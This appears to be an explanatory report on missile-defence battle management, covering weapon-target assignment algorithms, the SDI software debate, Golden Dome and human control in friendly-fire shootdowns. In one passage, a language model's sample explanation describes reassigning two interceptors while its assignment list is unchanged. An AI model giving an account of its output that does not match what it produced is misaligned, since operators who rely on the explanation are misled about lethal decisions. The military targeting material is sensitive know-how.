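Matching weapons to threats is hard when several weapons can attack the same threat, because the value of each shot then depends on the others. In the example, weapon B prevents 8 units of expected damage if it is the only weapon sent at threat 1, but only 0.8 if A goes there too. If each threat can receive only one weapon, the Hungarian algorithm finds the best plan in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of weapons, even when there are many possible plans.

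Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved in 1986 that the general problem is NP-complete. Nobody has found a method guaranteed to solve an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and such a method for one of these problems would give a fast method for all of them. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the planned American shield against ballistic missiles, cites NP-completeness as the reason for using heuristics, which are shortcuts that usually give good answers.

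The simplest shortcut is a greedy method, which takes the threats in order of priority and assigns each the best weapon left. In the example, it produces the plan that leaves 5.2. A marginal-return method repeatedly picks the single shot that prevents the most damage. It also assigns A to threat 1, which prevents 9, and then B to threat 2, so it produces the same poor plan. A pair-swapping method would then swap the two weapons and keep the change, because it leaves only 3.2. A report by the Naval Research Laboratory lists algorithms of all three kinds.

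Better mathematical methods have since made large problems manageable. Pytlak and colleagues tested several on a desktop computer. The fastest builds up a collection of promising weapon combinations for each target and finds optimal or very nearly optimal answers. It matched 400 weapons to 400 targets in about half a second, and 10,000 to 10,000 in about three minutes. Some cases still take much longer. With 5,000 targets, increasing the number of weapons from 5,000 to 7,500 raised the time from 22 seconds to more than 19 minutes.

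Planning several rounds of fire is harder, since the best first shots depend on what might survive them. Pytlak and colleagues approximate the best plan by planning all the rounds, firing the first, checking what is left and planning again. They simulated 400 weapons against 400 targets over three rounds, with no new attackers arriving. Compared with firing everything at once, this method roughly halved the total value of the surviving targets, from about 2,460 to 1,300. About 40 targets survived either way, so the improvement came entirely from changing which targets survived, based on the values in the formula.

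Computing time is therefore no longer the main obstacle to a good single-round plan for a battery facing eight missiles. An error in a value or a kill probability is likely to do more harm than a slightly imperfect solution.

### What learning-based methods add

Learning-based methods do most of the computing before the battle. Engineers train a neural network on millions of simulated decisions so that it can propose targets almost at once, without searching through plans. The network can also learn to account for factors missing from the standard formula, such as how long a gun takes to turn.

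In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a network to defend three zones, with values of 2, 5 and 10, against 50 attacking drones. At each step, the network chose a drone for each of four weapons to target. The simulated sensors made mistakes, such as misjudging a drone's size 20 percent of the time. In 500 simulated attacks, average damage was 40.7 percent with the network and 52.1 percent with a hand-written rule.

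This result is promising, but the rule the network was compared with was fairly weak. The rule used each drone's position and explosive power and the size and value of the zones, but ignored the drone's speed and direction and where the weapons were pointing. The network received the drones' recent positions and the weapons' angles, so better information may account for part of its advantage. Palmas did not compare the network with a method that solves the assignment problem. The drones followed fixed paths inside a space 200 metres wide, with no friendly or civilian aircraft among them. Palmas intends the network to help an operator who approves or changes its proposals, but the experiment had no operator.

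Language models can also match weapons to targets, but they are slower than some other methods. In a simulation, Autenrieb and Ostermann had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, assign ten interceptors to ten targets. It performed about as well as classical methods but took one to two seconds per answer. Pytlak and colleagues solved standard problems with ten weapons and ten targets in a few thousandths of a second.

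This approach was attractive because nobody had to set the four weights. The prompt still contained human judgements, including a threat level for each target, a priority for each defended site and an instruction to put high-priority sites first. An officer can read and change the threat levels and priorities, but can't tell how much a priority of 0.9 will count compared with a shorter distance.

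The model can also give a reason for its answer, which Autenrieb and Ostermann regard as an advantage. Operators should be careful with these explanations, however. In the sample answer, the explanation describes reassigning two interceptors, but the list of assignments is identical to the previous one in the sample prompt. The sample is only an illustration, but an operator in a hurry might well read the explanation and skip the list.

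Conventional methods can offer firmer assurances, though these are sometimes narrow. In *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty*, Pandey and Muniraj (2026) assign defenders to drones using explicit scores for urgency and uncertainty. They prove that, under their assumptions, the defenders will capture a first drone within a finite time of detecting the swarm. The proof covers only that first drone, but anyone can examine its assumptions and steps.

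A reviewer who has the inputs can use the standard formula to recalculate any plan's expected damage by hand. The reviewer can score a network's proposals in the same way, or run a conventional solver alongside the network, but the basis for those proposals is spread over thousands of learned numbers. Autenrieb and Ostermann say this limited interpretability restricts the use of such methods in safety-critical missions, and Palmas wants more work on interpretability before real-world use.

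Using a trained network also makes the zone values harder to correct. Palmas kept the three values fixed throughout training, and the network does not receive them as inputs. If everyone left the zone with a value of 10, an officer using the formula could change one number and rerun the calculation, but Palmas's network would keep defending the empty zone until an engineer retrained it.

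## Can battle management software be trusted before it has been used in war?

Most software becomes reliable because people use it, run into its faults and fix them. The software for a shield against nuclear missiles might be used in war only once. In the 1980s, American computer scientists argued over whether anyone could trust such a program, and their argument applies again to Golden Dome, the missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025.

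Computers had helped run air defence since the late 1950s, when the American SAGE network began combining radar reports and guiding interceptors towards bombers. In 1983 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started Strategic Computing, a programme to turn artificial intelligence research into military systems. One of its main projects was a battle management aid for the commanders of an aircraft carrier group.

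In March of the same year, President Reagan proposed what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a shield that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), a report by a panel advising the programme, describes three opportunities to stop a missile. The first is while its engines burn, a period of several minutes when it is easy to see and fairly fragile. It then releases about ten warheads, possibly with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The last phase, after the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, may take only 40 seconds. Battle management software would have to coordinate satellites and ground weapons through all three phases.

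### Why Parnas resigned

*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains the eight short essays that Parnas submitted when he resigned from the panel that June. He had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years and did not object to defence research in general.

Parnas began with a difference between software and most other engineering. If an engineer loads a beam slightly more heavily, it bends slightly more, so a few measurements are enough to estimate well how it behaves under the loads in between. A program has an enormous number of states, and a tiny change in its input can produce completely different behaviour. Programmers therefore depend on trial and error, often long after delivery. Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

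His case against the SDI software rested on six premises:

- **The enemy is unknown.** Programmers have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, for example when they choose which sensor readings to discard as noise. The enemy can make those assumptions false on the day of battle.
- **The network will be damaged in unpredictable ways.** Parnas had seen software cope with breakdowns only where they were rare, predictable and independent of one another, and where the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline. An attack on the shield would meet none of these conditions.
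- **Nobody can test the system realistically.** Even small changes to aircraft software go through ground and flight tests, and faults still appear in combat.
- **There is no time for repairs.** The battle would be over before programmers could correct anything, and there would be "little possibility of human intervention".
- **The workload is unknown.** The software must meet strict deadlines, but the amount of computing depends on how many objects the enemy launches and how they behave.
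- **The system is too large and changeable.** It would combine many sensors and weapons, each with complex software of its own that different teams would keep modifying.

Parnas concluded that nobody could ever be confident that the software would work. This follows fairly directly from the premises about the enemy, testing and repair. He also made the stronger claim that he could not build the system even with unlimited resources, and that 20 years of research would probably not change this. The premises support that claim less well, because an untested shield might still work, even if a president had no good grounds for relying on it.

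He did not think artificial intelligence would solve the problem. The AI programs he had in mind used rules copied from human experts, and he doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight.

### Eastport's answer was to change the shield

The panel he had left, the Eastport Study Group, agreed in its December 1985 report that the software would contain errors and could not be tested at full scale short of war. It still considered the software feasible within several years, provided that designers chose a shield that was easy to program.

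The contractors had planned the sensors and weapons first and treated battle management as an accessory that would make up less than 5 percent of the cost. The panel wanted battle management designed together with the sensors and weapons, and recommended dividing the satellites into battle groups that could fight largely on their own. A group might update its detailed picture of nearby missiles every hundredth of a second, while headquarters received a summary about once a second.

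This would waste some ammunition, because two satellites might shoot at the same missile. In the panel's preliminary simulations, satellites that chose their own targets while the missiles' engines were burning needed about 20 percent more shots than perfectly coordinated ones. The panel thought simpler software was worth the extra shots. In effect, it proposed giving up the best solution to the weapon-target assignment problem for one that engineers could check.

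Independent groups would also be easier to test. If each group worked when tested alone, engineers could infer that the whole shield would work, much as they did with America's nuclear missiles. In the panel's example, a missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, and planners can use that result to estimate how many would hit in a real attack.

The weak point is the assumption that failures are independent. Suppose a shield fires 1,000 interceptors, each with an 80 percent chance of success. If they fail independently, the number of hits will almost always be between 760 and 840. Now suppose the only cause of misses is a mistaken assumption about decoys that all the interceptors share, and that it makes every shot miss in one attack out of five. The average is still 800 hits, but each attack produces either 1,000 or none. Twenty separate tests of one interceptor each could easily give 16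 hits in both cases.

The panel proposed to guard against shared faults by having different companies build different parts. This would help with programming mistakes, which two teams are less likely to make in the same place. It would help much less if every team worked from the same wrong intelligence report about Soviet decoys.

Some coordination would also remain during the long coasting phase, when the shield would have to attack warheads in an order that kept any single area from being overwhelmed later. The panel admitted that engineers would have to rely on simulation to test this part, and a simulation includes only the enemy actions its programmers have thought of.

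The panel insisted that people would keep control of the groups. A commander could arm all or some of them, depending on the attack. But permitting a group to fight is not the same as approving each shot, so a group that then chose its own targets would count today as an autonomous weapon system.

Supporters of SDI made a similar case for decentralisation. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* accused critics of assuming that one unified program would run everything. That criticism does not apply to Parnas, who had described a network of computers and was concerned about the many connections between parts that changed separately.

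### A warning to Congress

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment to study the question. The advisory panel for the office's report, *SDI* (1988), included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had helped to write and assemble the Eastport report. The office concluded that there was a "significant probability" that the missile defense system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. It gave no figure, but explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. It defined catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary.

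The office pointed out that large systems such as the long-distance telephone network had become dependable only after extensive use and modification. SDI officials replied that the armed forces had deployed Minuteman nuclear missiles and the Aegis ship defence system without testing either completely.

Minuteman is a poor comparison for a full shield because its target is a fixed place that does nothing to confuse the missile's software. Aegis is a better comparison because it also faces an enemy who adapts. But crews can practise with Aegis against real aircraft and missiles, and engineers can learn from small engagements before a large one. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that Aegis and the older Safeguard system both differed too much from a full shield to serve as models for its software.

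By then, officials had also lowered the immediate goal. The first phase might stop anything from a few Soviet warheads to a modest fraction of them, and its purpose was to make Soviet planners less sure that an attack would succeed. The software problem is less damaging to the case for a shield with this goal, because Soviet planners could not have tested the American software either, and a defence that might fail could still have deterred them. An American president would have taken a much greater risk by acting as though the country were protected.

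### Which premises held

The United States ended SDI in 1993 without building the shield, so nobody found out how its software would have performed. Militaries have since used smaller missile defences in combat many times, and the record mostly supports Parnas's view that people come to trust software by using it.

Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) note in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* that warships in the Red Sea defeated hundreds of Houthi drones, and that Israel has tested its automatic warnings to civilians in thousands of real launches. Engineers can study each attack and change the software before the next. The premise about repairs is therefore much weaker for regional defence than for a single nuclear exchange. But experience does not remove every fault. Patriot had already been used in one war when it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

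The premise about the enemy has held up well, even against simple weapons. In January 2024, an attack drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, an American base in Jordan. It arrived while a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. Better data on the attack drone's speed or size might not have helped, because the difficulty was telling it apart from an aircraft the base expected.

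The premise about testing also holds for a large nuclear attack, as both sides accepted at the time. The premise about size is weaker today, because engineers now routinely run far larger systems than those of 1985, although they usually manage this by correcting the systems in daily use.

The current American missile defence network is closer to Eastport's design than to a single program that controls everything. Its Command and Control, Battle Management, and Communications system (C2BMC) combines tracks from radars and satellites and passes them to weapons such as Patriot, Aegis and the long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. Each has its own fire control software. Several of these weapons have been used in combat, but the network as a whole has never faced a large attack on the United States.

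### Golden Dome

Golden Dome has a narrower aim than Reagan's missile defense program. According to a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing transcript (2026), it should defend against "accidental, unauthorized, rogue, decapitation, and coercive attacks". Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* reports that the first phase concentrates on deterring a strike on the country's leaders and a limited attack by a rogue state. A smaller attack means fewer tracks for the software to handle. Engineers might also be able to correct the software before another attack, although the first attempt to kill the country's leaders could still succeed.

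General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, has put the command network first, as Eastport advised. In July 2025 he called the network his first line of effort, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Guetlein Talks Golden Dome Priorities, Says Missile Interceptors are Feasible*.

His plans seem to depart from Eastport's advice on coordination, though. Defense News' *Golden Dome has ‘pathways to pivot’ if delays arise, general says* (2026) reports that he told senators American weapons abroad have to be self-contained, but that this is "not the way we need to defend the United States". He wants to network many sensors and weapons so that the country has more interceptors available and each interception costs less. Eastport was willing to waste shots to avoid depending on coordination. If Golden Dome's weapons cannot fight well without the network, successful tests of the parts will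 be much weaker evidence that the whole system works.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how far this dependence goes, because the Pentagon has not published the design. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first two large tests checked software and new links between sensors and weapons, over longer distances than the programme's officials had ever used. One took place in New Mexico in June 2026. According to Defense Daily, Guetlein told reporters that an earlier test, in autumn 2025, hit its target exactly and showed that his approach to command and control was right. A hit is good evidence that the links worked against that target, but it does little to show that they would work against hundreds of objects launched by an enemy who is also jamming them.

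Officials have been fairly open about wanting AI in the command system. Berkowitz, an assistant secretary of defense, told the House Armed Services Committee in a written statement that an "artificial intelligence-enabled" battle management system would run the shield. The US Army planned to start by listing what human operators do at each air defence terminal, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025).

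They have been less definite about who will approve launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant quote Guetlein as saying in September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime, with "more and more automation" as the threat accelerates. Others have proposed more automation from the start. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, argued that the command system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Defense One (2025) quoted an industry speaker, Wald, who wanted to move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop" and cut the number of operators from a dozen to two.

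Guetlein's sliding scale is a reasonable response to limited time, but its most automated setting would be hard to trust because it would be used during the largest and fastest attack, the situation engineers are least able to test. Years of peacetime operation with human approval would provide little evidence about that setting unless engineers also recorded what the software would have done alone and compared it with what the humans decided.

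Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has accelerated, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. They want officials to write and rehearse the rules before the first interceptor enters service. They also searched the contracts awarded so far and found none for the rules that connect sensors to weapons. They work in the industry that would receive such contracts, but their questions about authority apply no matter who gets the work. DefenseScoop reports that nine companies are already guiding the command network's development.

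The time pressure depends partly on the choice of weapons. Interceptors in orbit would attack missiles in the first few minutes of flight, when there is hardly any time to ask a person. Guetlein acknowledged in April 2026 that these interceptors might be too expensive, according to Defense One's *Space-based missile defense may cost too much* (2026). Without them, the shield would mostly attack missiles later in flight, and people would have somewhat longer to decide.

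### What a proof can establish

Engineers now have better ways to find errors without using the software in a war. The strongest is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. The proofs that Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. In 2009, researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Program size is therefore a much weaker objection to formal verification than it was, and may eventually stop being one.

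His other objection was that nobody could prove the specification right. Let *P* be the program, *S* its specification, *W* the assumptions about the world and *R* the result the defenders want, such as an attack on every warhead. Verification establishes that

*P* ⇒ *S*

which means that if the program runs as written, it meets the specification. The defenders also need

*W* and *S* ⇒ *R*

A computer can check this second step too, but it cannot check that *W* is true. Suppose decoys are light and cool quickly in space, while heavy warheads cool slowly. The specification requires the program to treat slow-cooling objects as warheads, and a proof shows that the program always does. The enemy then puts small heaters in the decoys so that they cool slowly too. The program still meets its specification, but the shield wastes interceptors on decoys.

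Designers can make *W* safer by assuming less. For example, they can rely on the laws of motion to predict where a coasting object will go, whatever the enemy intends. But assuming less also makes *R* harder to guarantee. If a warhead and a decoy look identical to every sensor, no program can reliably tell them apart, however good its proof.

Machine learning has the same difficulty in another form. A neural network learns to recognise warheads from examples rather than from rules written by a human expert, which answers part of Parnas's complaint about AI. But the defenders have no examples of a decoy that the enemy has kept secret.

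Proof is more useful for rules about the defenders' own system. Engineers could specify that no interceptor launches without a valid human order, or that the software cannot switch itself to a more automatic setting. Neither rule requires a prediction about the enemy. If the proof covered all the relevant code and the hardware worked as assumed, it would be strong evidence that a person had to approve each launch, but it would not help that person judge whether the object on the screen was a missile.

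## What do mistaken shootdowns show about human control?

After a mistaken shootdown, investigators can often compare the computer's recordings with what the crew remember. Their reports are some of the best public evidence of how people and software each contribute to a decision to fire. The five cases below can be compared on what the system displayed, what the people believed, how long they had, what mode the system was in, and which orders applied. In every case somebody could have stopped the attack, and in at least four a person gave the order or fired the missile.

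| Case | What the system displayed | What people believed | Time to decide | Mode and orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing, with a civilian code | A fighter was about to attack | Under 4 minutes | The captain ordered the launch |
| British Tornado, 2003 | The symbol for an anti-radiation missile | A missile was coming at the battery | About 1 minute | The rules allowed firing in self-defence |
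| US F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile track | A missile was threatening US forces | No published figure | Automatic, with launchers on standby until ordered to ready |
| Ukraine International 752, 2020 | An aircraft on the wrong bearing | A missile was approaching Tehran | Under 1 minute | The operator needed permission and had none |
| US F/A-18, 2024 | An unknown track, later labelled a cruise missile | All friendly aircraft had landed | No published figure | The captain decided to fire; mode not public |

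### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The ship had the Aegis combat system. Its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter, challenged it several times by radio without getting an answer, and fired two missiles. All 290 people aboard died.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the investigation for US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his findings with what Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had first told the public. Crowe had repeated the crew's mistake, describing an aircraft outside the normal air corridor and diving at more than 500 miles per hour. Fogarty found that it was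 inside the corridor, climbing, and flying at 400 to 475 miles per hour. It was also transmitting on the civilian channel and not the military one, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories.

Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reports leaked findings that sailors under stress had misread the radar data and passed false information to the captain, Will Rogers. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* describes a period of 3 minutes and 45 seconds in which one team in the ship's command centre was also trying to sink the gunboats. A human was firmly in the loop and had more time than the Tornado crew or the Iranian operator. But Rogers relied on what his sailors told him, and extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check such reports against the data.

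The Pentagon did not treat the errors as negligence. An approving memo in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) called for the withdrawal of an administrative censure. But the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised to modify the displays that showed critical information about approaching targets. The ship's large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

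*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that software decisions by procurement officials and contractors were central to the risk of an accident in four cases, including the Vincennes, though it accepts that human error also played a part. The argument works well for the altitude display, which made a mistake easy to make and hard to notice. But the sailors who reported an attacking fighter had data in front of them showing a climbing airliner.

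### Two aircraft that Patriot took for missiles

Both Patriot accidents of 2003 began with an error by the machine. On 22 March, a US battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base, killing the pilot and navigator. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the symbol on the battery crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming directly at them. The aircraft did not answer the battery's coded query, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire in self-defence.

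Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles partly by their flight profile and partly by their failure to answer the identification query. Its criteria could have been limited to the threat known to exist in Iraq, but they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. They were so broad that a Tornado beginning its descent met them. According to the inquiry, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the Army trained its crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. FlightGlobal reported that this crew was watching up to 50 tracks, and that the battery had successfully engaged an Iraqi ballistic missile the day before.

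Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. The term fits this crew, but they had very little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have given no warning of it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The crew could have waited, but if the symbol had been right, they might have been killed while doing so.

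The American and British inquiries gave different weight to the transponder. US Central Command blamed its failure for the misidentification and found that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, along with the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, the Patriot crew's training and a return route planned without regard to where the Patriots were. The British account is more useful for preventing another accident because some transponders will always fail, and a battery that treats a missing reply as evidence of a missile needs another safeguard.

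Patriot shot down the F/A-18 on 2 April, when an order to bring launchers to ready made the system fire automatically. Central Command's summary, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), explains why nobody questioned the track. One battery reported a missile to a command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also concluded that the track was a missile and that the battery itself was the target. This agreement made the operators "increasingly confident".

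Agreement between sensors is weak evidence if they share a source of error. If three sensors each make a certain mistake once in 100 times, independently of one another, all three will make it together once in a million times. But if the same interference or software flaw causes the mistake in all three, they will all be wrong once in 100 times, and the two extra reports add nothing. Militaries link their sensors partly so that one can confirm another, so they need to know which ones can fail together.

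The published accounts disagree about what the operators were looking at before the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command said that they mistook the aircraft for a missile and that the command centre ordered two missiles launched. Hawley, who studied both Patriot accidents for the Army, says that the track was false and that the interceptor's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile that did not exist. He doubts the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an aircraft. In both accounts, nobody knowingly chose to attack an aircraft.

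An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director who gave the order because he had not stopped the attack after launch. Hawley considers the recommendation hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command eventually decided against disciplinary action.

### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war and judged its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

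It was much more critical of how Patriot coped with friendly aircraft. The encrypted system for identifying them had performed "very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis also shared much less information than people assumed, so that a battery could be "very much alone". (In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy one.)

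The board also thought Patriot's operating method was poorly suited to the war. The method was largely automatic, and the Army had taught operators to trust the software, which would make sense in a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq there were nine missile engagements and about 41,000 coalition sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for every engagement.

Suppose that the software recognises every missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. In a war with 9 missiles and 41,000 flights, it will raise about 13 alarms, and 4 of them, nearly a third, will be false. With 900 missiles and the same number of flights, there will still be about 4 false alarms, but they will make up fewer than 1 in 200 of the total. The software is equally accurate in both wars, but if an operator fires at every alarm, each shot is far more likely to be aimed at a friendly aircraft in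 the war with few missiles. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* makes a similar point, that automating the defences would have made more sense if the coalition had faced heavy missile attacks.

The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had added oversight to Patriot's firing decisions and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But it had not lengthened the training much, and similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is, in practice, fully automated.

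### Ukraine International Airlines 752

Early on 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq and prepared for retaliation, but left its airspace open to civilian flights. A few hours later, a Revolutionary Guards air defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off for Kyiv. All 176 people aboard died.

Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that the unit had moved and its crew had failed to realign the radar. The bearings on the operator's display were wrong by more than 100 degrees, so a plane climbing away from Tehran's main airport seemed to be approaching the city. The operator's message reporting the target did not reach his command. His procedures required permission to fire, but he fired without it less than a minute after detecting the aircraft, and then fired again.

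The report needs to be treated with caution because it came from the Iranian government, whose forces had fired the missiles. A Canadian forensic team, which had no access to the crash site, found no evidence that the attack was premeditated. The team held Iran's civilian and military authorities responsible, partly because they had not closed the airspace.

The Iranian operator and the Americans who shot down the Tornado were both poorly connected to their headquarters, but only the Iranian broke his rules. The rule he broke was sensible, but the equipment did not enforce it. A lock that prevented a launch without a valid order from headquarters would have saved the airliner. It would also stop a battery from firing whenever an enemy jammed the link, so an army has to decide in advance which failure it is more willing to risk.

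### USS Gettysburg

Just before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the second missed another jet by one or two plane lengths. The ship had also targeted a third jet, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), an account of the Navy's investigation.

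The two jets first appeared on Gettysburg's displays as "unknown", and the crew then mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the group. The crew thought every friendly aircraft had already landed. Link 16, the data link over which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours earlier that evening. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* adds that the ship had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and that a radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble.

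The ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had been failing intermittently for weeks, but the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. If such equipment fails without warning, its display can look much the same as when an aircraft does not reply. The fault was in the aircraft's transponder in 2003 and in the ship's equipment in 2024, but both crews could take a missing reply as evidence of an enemy. A useful safeguard would be a display that shows whether the aircraft did not reply or the equipment could not query it.

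The investigators mostly blamed the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their conclusion that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology. According to The Washington Times (2025), the investigation found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

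The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the group and of "forceful backup", meaning that subordinates did not speak up firmly enough. There is good evidence for this, since Gettysburg ran the group's air defence but had operated with the group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. But the summary does not mention the faulty equipment. The War Zone reports that a Navy officer said the identification fault affected ships "across the board", and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown on correcting deficiencies in Aegis. This spending suggests that technical faults played a larger part than the summary indicates.

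Somebody on a voice circuit said "Stop shooting at us" during the attack. The battle watch captain, the officer who could have called it off, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Supervisors have to realise that an attack is a mistake before they can stop it for that reason, and here the second missile followed the first within about a minute.

Because the Navy redacted much of the report, public accounts do not make clear which mode Aegis was in, so the case cannot show whether one mode is safer than another. It does suggest that excessive trust is not limited to Patriot. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses Patriot and Aegis as a joint case study of the bias that an organisation's policies and procedures can introduce.

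Two shootdowns in 2026 are harder to use as evidence about human control. US Central Command announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American jets in March, and Kuwait acknowledged it. But Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter had fired all three missiles. It is not publicly known what information or orders the pilot had. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft shot down a US F-16 in the Middle East on 4 December, and that the military was still investigating two days later.

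### Has air defence lowered the standard of human control?

Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that air defence has lowered the standard of human control that armed forces accept, although many diplomats and campaigners treat it as an acceptable use of automation because it operates under strict limits. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated features of 28 air defence systems and studied several accidents closely, including Iran Air 655, the Patriot losses, Flight 752 and Malaysia Airlines 17, which a missile brought down over eastern Ukraine in 2014.

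Bode and Watts argue that as militaries gave more tasks to machines, operators went from actively controlling weapons to supervising them. They call the remaining role "minimal but impossibly complex" because the operator has little to do most of the time, but must understand a complicated system well enough to catch a rare error within seconds. Human control can therefore be meaningless in a particular attack, because the operator cannot really deliberate, and it can also become less meaningful over the years as each new system leaves people a little less to do.

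Bode and Watts also argue that the way militaries use air defence systems shapes norms, meaning shared ideas of what is appropriate. At least 89 militaries use these systems. If they treat a supervisor with a few seconds and an abort button as sufficient control, that becomes the standard without any government having to defend it. Bode and Watts worry that this will undercut the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, where states have been trying to agree on a standard openly.

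The account of the operator's job is well supported. Hawley reached much the same view from inside the US Army. He says nobody ever clearly defined the official requirement for "positive human control", and developers could meet it with little more than "a warm body" at the console. An American general told Hawley's laboratory that the work was 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic.

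The evidence for a declining norm is more mixed. The claim is supported by the Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode, which it had once told crews to avoid but was still relying on in 2003, when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. But after the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved the shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place. Bode and Watts acknowledge that accidents have led to tactical changes, but argue that the accidents have not prompted a deeper reassessment of automation. That is fair, though the changes make the decline look less steady than they imply. The Vincennes also fits the claim poorly, because its captain made a deliberate decision based on what people told him.

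Bode and Watts want international law to require that operators understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, know enough about the situation, and can scrutinise its outputs. The crew that shot down the Tornado had the formal power to decide but little of this knowledge or ability to scrutinise. Better training would have given them some of it, but could not have supplied the missing radio equipment, and Bode and Watts warn that training will not solve every problem.

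### What accident reports leave out

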